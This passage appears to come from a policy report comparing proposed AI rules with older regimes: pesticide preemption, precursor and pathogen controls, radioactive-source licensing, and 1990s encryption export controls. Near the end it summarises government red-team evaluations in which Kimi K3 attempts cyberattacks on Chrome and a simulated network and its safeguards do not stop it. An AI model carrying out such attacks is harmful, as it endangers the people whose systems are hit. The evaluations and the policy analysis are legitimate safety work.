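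The law would be harder to enforce than FIFRA. Dicamba that drifts curls the leaves in the next field, and a state inspector can visit the farm. Someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer may leave nothing for an inspector to find until he has done harm. Conditions that users can rarely meet would also fail for AI, as they have for dicamba. If a developer required a doctor to read every page of a patient's records before relying on the model's summary, the summary would save no time, and hospitals would soon ignore the rule.

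No court has decided how federal approval of an AI model's documentation would affect state lawsuits, and *Durnell* does not discuss AI. The law firm Dechert expects *Durnell*'s reasoning to extend to products with similar preemption statutes, such as over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. Applying it to AI is an inference, and the result would depend on what Congress wrote.

Suppose Congress created an agency to approve model documentation and copied FIFRA's preemption clause. The agency approves a document that recommends a model for summarising patients' records and does not warn that the model often omits drug allergies. After one such omission, a patient has a severe reaction and sues the developer. If the agency had reviewed this type of risk, and the developer could not change the document on its own, *Durnell* suggests that a claim based on the missing warning would fail. A claim that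 the developer had trained or tested the model carelessly might survive, because it does not concern the document. Under a clause like the one for medical devices, which covers any state requirement relating to safety or effectiveness, that claim could fail too.

If the law only required developers to file their documentation, their case for immunity would be much weaker, because the agency, much like the Secretary of Agriculture in 1947, would not have decided which warnings were necessary. And if Congress included no preemption clause, a court might follow *Wyeth v. Levine* and let the patient's claim proceed.

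States would keep some power even under a clause like FIFRA's. Missouri cannot make Monsanto add a cancer warning to Roundup's label, but it can ban the product. Similarly, a state that thought a model's approved documentation was inadequate might be able to stop hospitals from using the model, but not make the developer add a sentence about allergies.

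## Buyer checks and possession licences for hazardous materials

American dealers must check that a buyer is a certified applicator before selling them the herbicide paraquat. Governments require similar checks for materials that have ordinary uses but could help someone make a bomb, an illegal drug or a biological weapon. Some regimes require the seller to find out the buyer's identity and intended use. Others require anyone who holds the material to have a licence, however they obtained it. A seller's check takes little effort, but it happens only at the sale. A licence lets a regulator inspect the holder for years afterwards, so governments mostly reserve it for materials that few people need.

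### Explosives precursors in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) aims to limit the public's access to "explosives precursors", chemicals that could help someone make a bomb, and to ensure that businesses throughout the supply chain report suspicious transactions.

The European Union regulation has two lists of precursors. Article 5 forbids businesses to supply those on the "restricted" list to the public, and forbids members of the public to import, possess or use them. The ban applies only above set concentrations. The limit for hydrogen peroxide is 12 percent, so pharmacies can still sell the weak solution people use as a disinfectant.

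A member state may license members of the public to hold some restricted precursors up to a second concentration limit, which is 35 percent for hydrogen peroxide. Before granting a licence, officials must consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a safer product would work, how they will store it and whether they have a criminal record. A licence lasts at most three years.

Businesses and farmers can buy restricted precursors without a licence, but the seller must ask for proof of identity, the customer's trade and the intended use, and keep this information for 18 months. The seller does not have to ask again if it has checked the same customer within the past year and the order is not unusual.

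Anyone may buy the chemicals on the second list, which includes acetone, the solvent in many nail-varnish removers. But sellers and online marketplaces must report within 24 hours any suspicious transaction involving a chemical on either list. A transaction may be suspicious if, for example, the buyer cannot explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity or refuses to show identification.

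This system relies on the judgement of shop staff, and a buyer with a good cover story may well get past them. Bombings are too rare for anyone to measure how many the law has prevented.

### Drug precursors and the shock of 1995

The illegal drug trade offers better evidence because it is large and continuous. Since 1988 the United States has regulated chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and the Drug Enforcement Administration now keeps two lists of them. Companies that make, import or distribute chemicals on the first list must register with the agency. For most chemicals on either list, sellers must identify the customer and keep a record of any sale above a set quantity. Sellers must also report suspicious orders.

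In mid-1995 the authorities shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the precursors used by American methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared drug prices, hospital records and arrests before and after the shutdowns, mainly in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

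The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months.

The intervention affected the whole national market, so the study had no unaffected comparison group. But it is hard to think of anything else that would have changed price, purity and hospital admissions so sharply at the same time. The effect was large because a few companies dominated the supply, and it faded as producers found substitutes. Pollack concluded pessimistically in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* that suppliers have too many ways to adapt.

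Congress later extended the checks to pharmacies. Since 2006, buyers of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine have had to show identification and sign a logbook. A customer may buy up to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, more than an adult taking the maximum dose every day would need. Some states required a prescription as well. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker concluded that prescription-only laws can reduce the number of small domestic laboratories but are unlikely to have much effect on methamphetamine use, because production may move elsewhere. They found no evidence that the law they studied had affected prices.

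Having fewer home laboratories is still a benefit, because they catch fire and poison residents. But the restrictions also had a drawback for honest customers. To keep their cold remedies on open shelves, many manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, and in 2023 the FDA's outside advisers concluded that phenylephrine taken by mouth does not relieve a blocked nose.

Precursor controls may work better against terrorists than against drug producers, who have customers, profits and years in which to find another supplier. Someone planning a single attack has less money and fewer contacts, and each failed purchase may lead the police to him. This is only an inference, but it suggests the recovery of the methamphetamine market is a poor guide to how well the European law works.

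### The select-agent programme

The United States first regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens and only later their possession. In 1995 an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection, and prosecutors had to charge him with fraud because having the bacteria was not a crime. Congress responded in 1996. It told the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and write procedures for transferring them, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress then restricted who could access the listed agents and required holders to register.

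The list has several dozen entries, including the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and the toxin ricin. A laboratory that wants to work with one must register with the federal government, name an official responsible for compliance, keep an inventory and admit inspectors. Everyone with access needs a security risk assessment, in which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) checks for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction or involvement in terrorism. The laboratory needs approval before it receives an agent from another laboratory, and must report any loss or theft immediately.

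The programme also allows for people who acquire an agent by accident. A hospital laboratory that finds anthrax in a patient's sample does not need to have registered beforehand. It must report the finding and then usually has seven days to destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered laboratory.

A licence offers less protection against someone who already has one. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters. As an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, he was the sort of person a laboratory would have registered. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

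The rules may also slow research on vaccines and treatments. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. The number of papers and researchers rose after 2002, so the rules did not drive scientists out of the field, but each paper cost far more. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports that anthrax research produced 17 papers per million dollars of funding before the laws and three afterwards, while Ebola research produced 14 before and six afterwards.

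According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*, the team attributed the loss of efficiency to the laws and also found that the laws restricted international collaboration. Some of the loss probably came from the large increase in government spending on these pathogens after 2001, because a field that suddenly receives a lot of money has to build laboratories and train newcomers before it publishes more. The researchers used *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium, as a control, which helps to rule out changes that affected all research on microbes, but not the effects of a surge in biodefence funding.

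### Radioactive sources

Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, and construction companies use it in gauges that measure moisture in soil. A terrorist could use it in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires a licence to possess it. Forty states, known as Agreement States, have taken over much of this licensing from the commission.

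Regulators sort quantities of radioactive material into five categories, from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* describes the categories by what would happen to someone who held or stayed near an unshielded source. A category 1 source could kill that person within an hour. A category 3 source could cause permanent injury after several hours, but is unlikely to kill even after days or weeks.

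For categories 1 and 2, the regime combines a possession licence with a buyer check. The NRC's *Additional requirements for transfer of category 1 and category 2 quantities* (2013) requires the seller to confirm, with the regulator or through the NRC's verification system, that the buyer's licence covers the type, form and quantity of material. For category 1, the seller must also check the delivery address. Sellers of category 3 quantities may rely on the buyer's copy of the licence without contacting the regulator.

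The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has tested these controls by acting as a criminal might. In the first test, described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. The NRC sent one of them a licence about four weeks after it applied. The company had no office, but when the NRC's examiner asked it to certify that it would return its machines to its office between jobs, the investigators did so.

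The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on how much the company could buy. Two suppliers accepted the altered copy, and one offered a volume discount on twice as many machines as the investigators had requested. Together, the machines would have contained a category 3 quantity. The second company had applied to an Agreement State, but the investigators withdrew that application when officials said they would visit the company's office.

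GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes the next test, in which investigators rented empty premises for three fictitious companies and did not try to make them look like working businesses. Site visits stopped two of the applications. In the third case, the official accepted their assurances, and the investigators obtained a licence. They used it to get sellers to commit to supplying several category 3 quantities that added up to category 2. In 2019 the NRC updated its guidance to require an in-person visit to every unknown applicant.

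The third time, the investigators bypassed the regulators. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), they forged licences using images from the internet, and two vendors sold them category 3 quantities of radioactive material. The investigators refused delivery, so the material went back to the sellers. The NRC adds that a third order failed because someone recognised the licence as a fake.

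The obvious remedy is to make sellers verify category 3 licences with the regulator, as they already do for categories 1 and 2. The NRC's draft rule, *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability*, would have required this, but the commissioners split two to two on it in March 2024. According to GAO, the commission had taken no further action by March 2026.

NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) would loosen some controls on about 80,000 of the most dangerous quantities. Companies would no longer have to reinvestigate people with unescorted access every ten years, or verify each week that their category 2 material was still there. They would retrain staff and coordinate with the local police every three years instead of every year, unless something important changed.

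The commission says no reinvestigation since 2013 has led a company to revoke anyone's access. This is a good reason to doubt that reinvestigations catch many people, although they may deter some. The case for dropping the weekly check is weaker. The commission says workers handle many category 2 sources, such as radiography devices, so often that they would notice a theft anyway, but this reasoning does not apply to a source that sits unused in a storeroom. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule.

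Congress has let another security regime lapse entirely. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, plants that held more than set quantities of about 300 chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. The riskiest plants, more than 3,000 of them, also needed a security plan and had to check workers against the government's terrorist watch list. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023, so the department could no longer inspect plants or check names. Congress had not renewed it by the start of 2025.

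### What makes these controls possible

All these regimes depend on someone being able to identify the item. A chemical has a name and a concentration, and a radioactive source gives off radiation that a detector can measure. Pathogens are harder to identify because laboratories can alter them, but regulators can still list them by species.

The controls also work better when few people have a legitimate reason to hold the item. A regulator can visit every laboratory that wants to work with Ebola but not every household that buys cold medicine, so Congress limited how much each shopper could buy instead of requiring a licence.

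Officials also need to be able to trace transfers. The sellers in the GAO's tests kept records, but each saw only its own sale, so nobody noticed that several small purchases added up to a more dangerous quantity.

Finally, the item has to be hard to copy. A thief can't duplicate a radioactive source but could grow many vials of bacteria from one. The select-agent programme therefore depends more heavily on keeping thieves from getting the first vial, and on the skill and equipment needed to grow a dangerous pathogen.

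### Cloud computing, vetted access and DNA orders

The most direct AI counterpart to a buyer check would apply to companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that American providers verify the identity of customers who buy enough computing power to train an advanced model. "Know your customer" is the banking industry's term for such checks. Providers would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could also require providers to refuse service.

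The trigger would be the total number of computing operations. Providers could calculate this from the chip-hours on a customer's bill, without looking at what the customer was doing. The government would adjust the threshold as training became more efficient. Providers would have to cooperate, since a customer could otherwise split a large job among several of them, as the GAO's investigators split their purchases among vendors.

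A cloud provider has a major advantage over a chemical seller because it can cut off a customer at any time. Egan and Heim contrast this with chips, which nobody can recall after export. But the scheme would not cover a company that trains models on its own hardware unless the government extended it, and a shell company with convincing papers might deceive a cloud provider as easily as one deceived the sellers of radioactive sources.

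SB 1047 would have required similar checks in California. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower federal rule requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions.

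Developers can also check who uses a model's most dangerous functions. For example, the ordinary version of a model might refuse to write code that exploits a security flaw. A hospital's security team could use a version that helps, once it had proved its identity and purpose. Companies introduced such schemes voluntarily. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with filters against questions about biological weapons, it allowed exemptions for vetted users with legitimate scientific work. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security professionals, in February 2026.

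Vetted access resembles the licence for strong hydrogen peroxide, because most people get the weak version and a few can apply for the strong one. It may be easier to enforce, because the developer can monitor what an approved customer does and withdraw access, while a chemical seller can't see how a buyer uses the product. However, a company that runs such a scheme voluntarily decides who qualifies, and can relax its standards when a competitor does.

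AI policy and the older controls on pathogens overlap on synthetic DNA. Researchers order DNA from manufacturers, many of which compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. These checks matter for AI because someone who gets a plan for a pathogen from a model still needs physical material to carry it out.

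The select-agent rules cover only some of this material. They apply to DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and to genes for the toxic forms of listed toxins. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* criticises the programme for covering whole genomes but not shorter "sequences of concern".

American companies that sell synthetic DNA have mostly screened their orders voluntarily. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. Such a rule does not cover buyers who use their own money, as a terrorist probably would. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of a new law on biotechnology.

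### Why published weights are different

A government could license possession of a model's weights while the developer keeps them private. Few organisations would hold them, and inspectors could check who had access and how the developer guarded against theft, as they do at a laboratory that works with anthrax. The main difference is that a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. An inventory check would not reveal the theft, so the developer would have to detect it from network records.

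Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no sale takes place at which someone could check the buyer. People download the files from public websites and can easily pass them on to others. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. Many of these were repeat downloads or altered versions, but the number of holders is still likely to be far larger than any licensing agency could manage. The files would also become harder to identify, since fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the numbers in them.

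Laws sometimes ban the possession of digital files. Most countries, for example, make it a crime to possess images of child sexual abuse, and the police can search for copies of known images. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to keep such an image, so finding one on a suspect's computer is usually strong evidence of a crime. But under a licensing system for model weights, anyone with a licence could lawfully keep the file, so the police would have to check the owner's licence to know whether a copy was lawful. They would first need a reason to search the computer.

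A government could instead ban everyone from possessing a particular published model. The ban would deprive honest users of the model, and people with the worst intentions would be the most likely to keep a hidden copy. A licence requirement would therefore have to apply before publication, when the developer still controls the copies.

Checks on people who buy or rent computing power could still cover some of those who download a model. The largest open-weight models need several expensive processors, which many users rent from a cloud provider. But smaller models run on an ordinary laptop, and a laptop seller would have no reason to ask buyers what they planned to do with it.

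## The rise and relaxation of cryptography export controls

In the 1990s, the United States tried to stop encryption software from spreading abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The federal government treated most encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles, because foreigners who encrypted their messages well would be harder to spy on. Americans could make, sell and use any encryption at home, but they usually needed a licence to send it abroad.

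These controls were an upstream rule because they restricted exporters based on the software's technical properties, even though most buyers only wanted to protect things like payments and email. Like the export controls on supercomputers, they are therefore a partial counterexample to Perault's claim about how governments have treated technologies. Opponents of controls on open-weight models can also cite the cryptography controls, because the government later gave up most of them.

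### Key lengths and licences

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department kept the United States Munitions List and licensed exports of the items on it. For encryption, it relied on advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Exporting without a licence could bring up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The rules were lighter for software that only checked passwords or identities, and banks could usually get licences for stronger encryption.

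For most other products, approval depended largely on key length. An attacker can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if it used either of two specified ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. A company with a stronger product could apply for individual licences, sell a weaker version abroad, or sell the weaker version to everyone. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to foreigners.

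The 40-bit limit soon became too low to stop a determined attacker. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 computers to break a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

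### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it on the internet, and it quickly spread abroad. In 1993 the Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then people worldwide were using PGP.

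The export controls did not cover printed books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters printed the source code of a new version, shipped the books to Europe and scanned the pages there. The controls delayed foreign users only until volunteers had corrected the scanning errors.

The Clinton administration tried another approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police listen. The government would split each chip's master key between two federal agencies, which would release their halves to investigators with legal authority. During each call, the chip transmitted that call's key, encrypted with the master key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, discovered that only a 16-bit checksum protected this transmission. A user could try random values until one passed, after about 65,536 attempts on average, and then hold an encrypted conversation that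 the police could not decrypt.

Clipper was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government bought it. Foreigners had particularly little reason to want a telephone whose encryption keys the American government held.

### What the courts held about code as speech

Three plaintiffs challenged the controls under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. All three wanted to distribute source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A computer translates source code into object code, which it can run but people can hardly read.

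Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed in the back. The department said the book needed no licence but a disk containing the same code did. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal district court in Washington rejected his challenge. The judge held that courts could not review the decision to put the disk on the Munitions List. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covers source code, and upheld the restriction because the government's aim was to protect its intelligence gathering, not to suppress Karn's ideas. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the rules had changed, without ruling on the speech claim.

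Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented. In April 1996 a federal district court in California held that source code is speech. That December, it held that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It later reached the same conclusion about the rules that replaced that system.

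The government appealed, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that encryption source code is expressive because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. It found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked firm time limits and adequate court review. It stressed that its decision did not make all software expressive, and it did not rule on object code. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way of controlling a computer.

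The appeal ruling in *Bernstein* has no legal force, though people still cite the case as having established that code is speech. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules before that hearing could take place, and the case ended in 2003 without a decision on whether the new rules were constitutional.

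Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. A federal district court ruled against him in 1998, holding that the First Amendment did not protect the export of encryption source code, because such code is mainly functional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming.

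The Sixth Circuit appeal was the only one of the three to produce a lasting ruling on speech, and it left the government considerable latitude to regulate code. The court said the government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. It sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met this test.

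### How the government relaxed the controls

In May 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a study requested by Congress. The committee included former intelligence and law enforcement officials, and most members received classified briefings. The committee accepted that widespread encryption would hamper spying and police work, but concluded that its benefits outweighed these drawbacks. Those benefits include preventing crime, for example by protecting trade secrets and bank transfers. The committee recommended gradually relaxing export controls, starting with 56-bit products, but not eliminating them.

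That November, President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the Munitions List to the control of the Commerce Department, which regulates exports of ordinary goods with military uses. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery" systems, which would give the authorities another way to obtain keys. Clinton's order stated that the government controlled encryption software because of what it could do, not because of any information it contained. The government took the same position in court. Printed source code stayed exempt, but the controls applied to the same code on a disk or website.

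At the end of 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and let banks, insurers and some other businesses abroad buy stronger ones.

The largest change came on 14 January 2000, when a new rule let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. Anyone could post publicly available source code online without a review, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. Exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea remained restricted.

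Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list, so "abandonment" overstates this change. A company must work out how the rules classify its product before exporting it. It can classify most ordinary products itself, though it must list some of them in an annual report. Makers of more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment, must submit technical details to the government and wait 30 days. They must also report many of their sales twice a year, and they need a licence to sell some of these products to foreign governments.

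Published source code now has very few restrictions. Since 2021, developers who publish it have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, such as a secret method that no recognised standards body has adopted. The export rules no longer apply to the published code once they have given any required notice.

### Why the controls gave way

The availability of encryption products abroad was probably the strongest argument for relaxing the controls. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A German bank that could not buy strong encryption software from an American company could buy it from a German one. Foreign cryptography was also good enough that the US government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard in 2000.

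The ease of copying software at almost no cost mattered most for programs like PGP, which could spread without a sales department. It explains less about why the government let large companies sell strong encryption abroad. Microsoft and Netscape had offices and customers and risked heavy losses if they broke the controls, so they generally obeyed them. For several years, the controls kept strong encryption out of much of the software that foreigners bought, even though experts could easily find it elsewhere.

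Commercial demand for encryption gave opponents of the export controls their political strength. The National Research Council estimated that the controls cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in lost sales, and online shopping soon gave many more businesses a reason to want strong encryption. By 1999, more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

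Encryption's defensive value made it easier for officials to give in to pressure to relax export controls. Protecting banks benefits national security, and the government could not easily weaken encryption for foreign spies without also weakening it for foreign branches of American companies.

The constitutional risk is harder to assess. The White House announced the new policy in September 1999, four months after the government lost the *Bernstein* appeal, and the exemption for published source code addressed much of Bernstein's complaint. But the panel had ruled only on source code, while most customers bought object code, and the government had begun relaxing the rules on commercial products years earlier. The lawsuits probably did more to free published source code than retail products.

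### The lasting cost of weak encryption

Export rules led programmers in the 1990s to build weak "export-grade" ciphers into the protocol that protects web traffic, so that American websites could communicate with foreign browsers. Many website operators left these ciphers switched on after the rules changed.

*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche et al., 2015) described an attack called FREAK. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on an encryption method. An attacker who controlled part of the network could alter the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. The website would then send a 512-bit RSA key, which an attacker can break by factoring a large number. Some browsers accepted this key even though they had not asked for it. Breaking it took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing power, and the attacker could then read or alter the traffic. More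 than a third of websites with certificates that browsers trusted still offered these weak keys, including the NSA's public website.

Two months later, Adrian and colleagues described Logjam, a related attack, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). The attack exploited the export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys. The flaw was in the protocol, so even a browser without bugs could be vulnerable. Many websites used the same 512-bit number in their calculations. After about a week of computation on that number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. The attack worked against 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites.

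Americans who visited these sites were also at risk, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring weak encryption for export. Similarly, if a government made AI developers sell foreigners models that were worse at finding security flaws, programmers abroad might write less secure software, and Americans would use some of it.

### Control number 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that now regulates encryption exports, tried to control model weights in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule mainly covered chips but also created control number 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, and counted any later fine-tuning toward that total, according to Mondaq. BIS believed no existing model met the conditions.

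The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) would have required a licence to export the model weights it controlled to any country, with an exception for companies based in certain allied countries. The bureau would normally have refused applications for other destinations. The rule also covered weights that foreigners produced with controlled American chips, including fine-tuned or compressed versions. It warned cloud providers that they might be aiding an illegal export if they helped certain foreign companies train such a model.

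The rule did not apply to published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold would therefore rise as developers published larger models. For example, if someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a licence.

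A third exemption covered closed models built on published ones, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training total, whichever was higher. A company that used 3 × 10^25 operations to adapt a published model that had taken 4 × 10^26 to train could therefore export the result.

These exemptions applied the main lesson of the encryption controls, since refusing to export a closed model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. But the rule compared models by training compute, not ability, so a published model that was unusually good for its size would not have exempted the closed models it outperformed.

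The rule also treated publication in the opposite way from the 1996 encryption rules. Junger needed a licence to post his programs on a website. An AI developer would have needed a licence to send its model weights privately to one customer in India, but could have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

BIS never applied any of this. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule, according to Pillsbury, and officials received instructions not to enforce it. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. In 2026 GAO found that the announcement was not a final action, but that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

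The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded 4E091 on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed 4E091. Closed models were still subject to export controls under other powers, which the Commerce Department had used in June to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because nobody ever needed a licence under 4E091, its history provides no evidence of whether such a control would work.

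### Open-weight models in 2026

The case for treating open-weight models like encryption rests mainly on the models Chinese companies now give away. In June 2026 Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets people use and alter them freely. In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models processed about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. They also accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*.

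These models are not far behind the best closed ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If these estimates are right, keeping a closed model's weights from foreign customers denies them most of its abilities for well under a year. Banning American developers from publishing weights might not cause even that delay, because foreign customers could use Chinese models instead.

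But a delay of six to eight months may be useful. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer can let defenders use it first and fix the flaws before attackers have anything similar. By the late 1990s, the encryption controls could not provide such a head start because foreign companies already sold products as strong as American ones.

Strong encryption was cheap to create as well as to copy. Bernstein invented his method as a student, and programmers printed a working version of RSA on T-shirts. By contrast, *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of training the most advanced AI models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running them. The supply of powerful open-weight models therefore depends on a few companies. If the Chinese government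 told its companies to stop publishing weights, people could keep the models they had already downloaded, but few organisations could afford to train better ones and give them away.

Training also requires scarce chips, which are much easier to control than files. Encryption software had no similar hardware for governments to restrict, since anyone could run it on an ordinary computer. Just Security doubts that export controls can determine who leads in AI, but accepts that controls on chip-making equipment impose meaningful costs and delays. Chinese companies have nevertheless trained strong models under chip controls, and it is hard to know how much further ahead they would be without those controls.

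The strongest objection to the parallel is that encryption mainly protects its user, while a model can also be used to attack other people. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. In one test, the model had to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did so in about 20 cases. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

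These results suggest that open models lag further behind in cyberattacks than CAISI's general estimates imply. However, the evaluators had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had access to the same abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal who can try repeatedly can also benefit from a model that succeeds only once in ten attempts.

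Models can help defenders too, so this difference from encryption is one of degree. But the National Research Council could weigh encryption's benefits against a fairly well-understood drawback, that intelligence agencies and police would read fewer messages. The drawbacks of publishing a model depend on what it can do, which changes with each release.

The constitutional argument may also be weaker for model weights. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but people don't read billions of numerical parameters to learn their author's ideas. In that way weights are more like object code, which the *Bernstein* panel did not rule on. Researchers do study weights to learn how models work, so a court might still give them some protection.

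The history of encryption therefore gives good reason not to control a model when foreigners can already download an equally capable one, but much less reason to let a developer publish the first model with a dangerous new ability. 4E091 did not distinguish between these cases, because it exempted every model with published weights, however capable.

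## Export controls based on end use and end user

The encryption rules applied to products on a published list. But no government can list everything that might help someone build a weapon, because weapons programmes also buy ordinary pumps, valves and computers. Most large exporting countries therefore also have catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the government tells it, that the item is going to a forbidden use or user.

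Export controls based on end use and end user look like the kind of rule that opponents of SB 1047 wanted. A company can sell a pump to a dairy without a licence, but needs one to sell it to a nerve-gas factory. Yet in June 2026 the United States used a power of this kind against two AI models, and for a time nobody could use them.

### Weapons built from ordinary goods

In the 1980s Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta with help from Imhausen-Chemie, a West German company that disguised the project as a pharmaceutical factory in Hong Kong. The disguise was plausible because both kinds of factory need much the same equipment. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had equipped a secret nuclear weapons programme partly with Western goods that were not on any control list or fell just short of the lists' technical limits.

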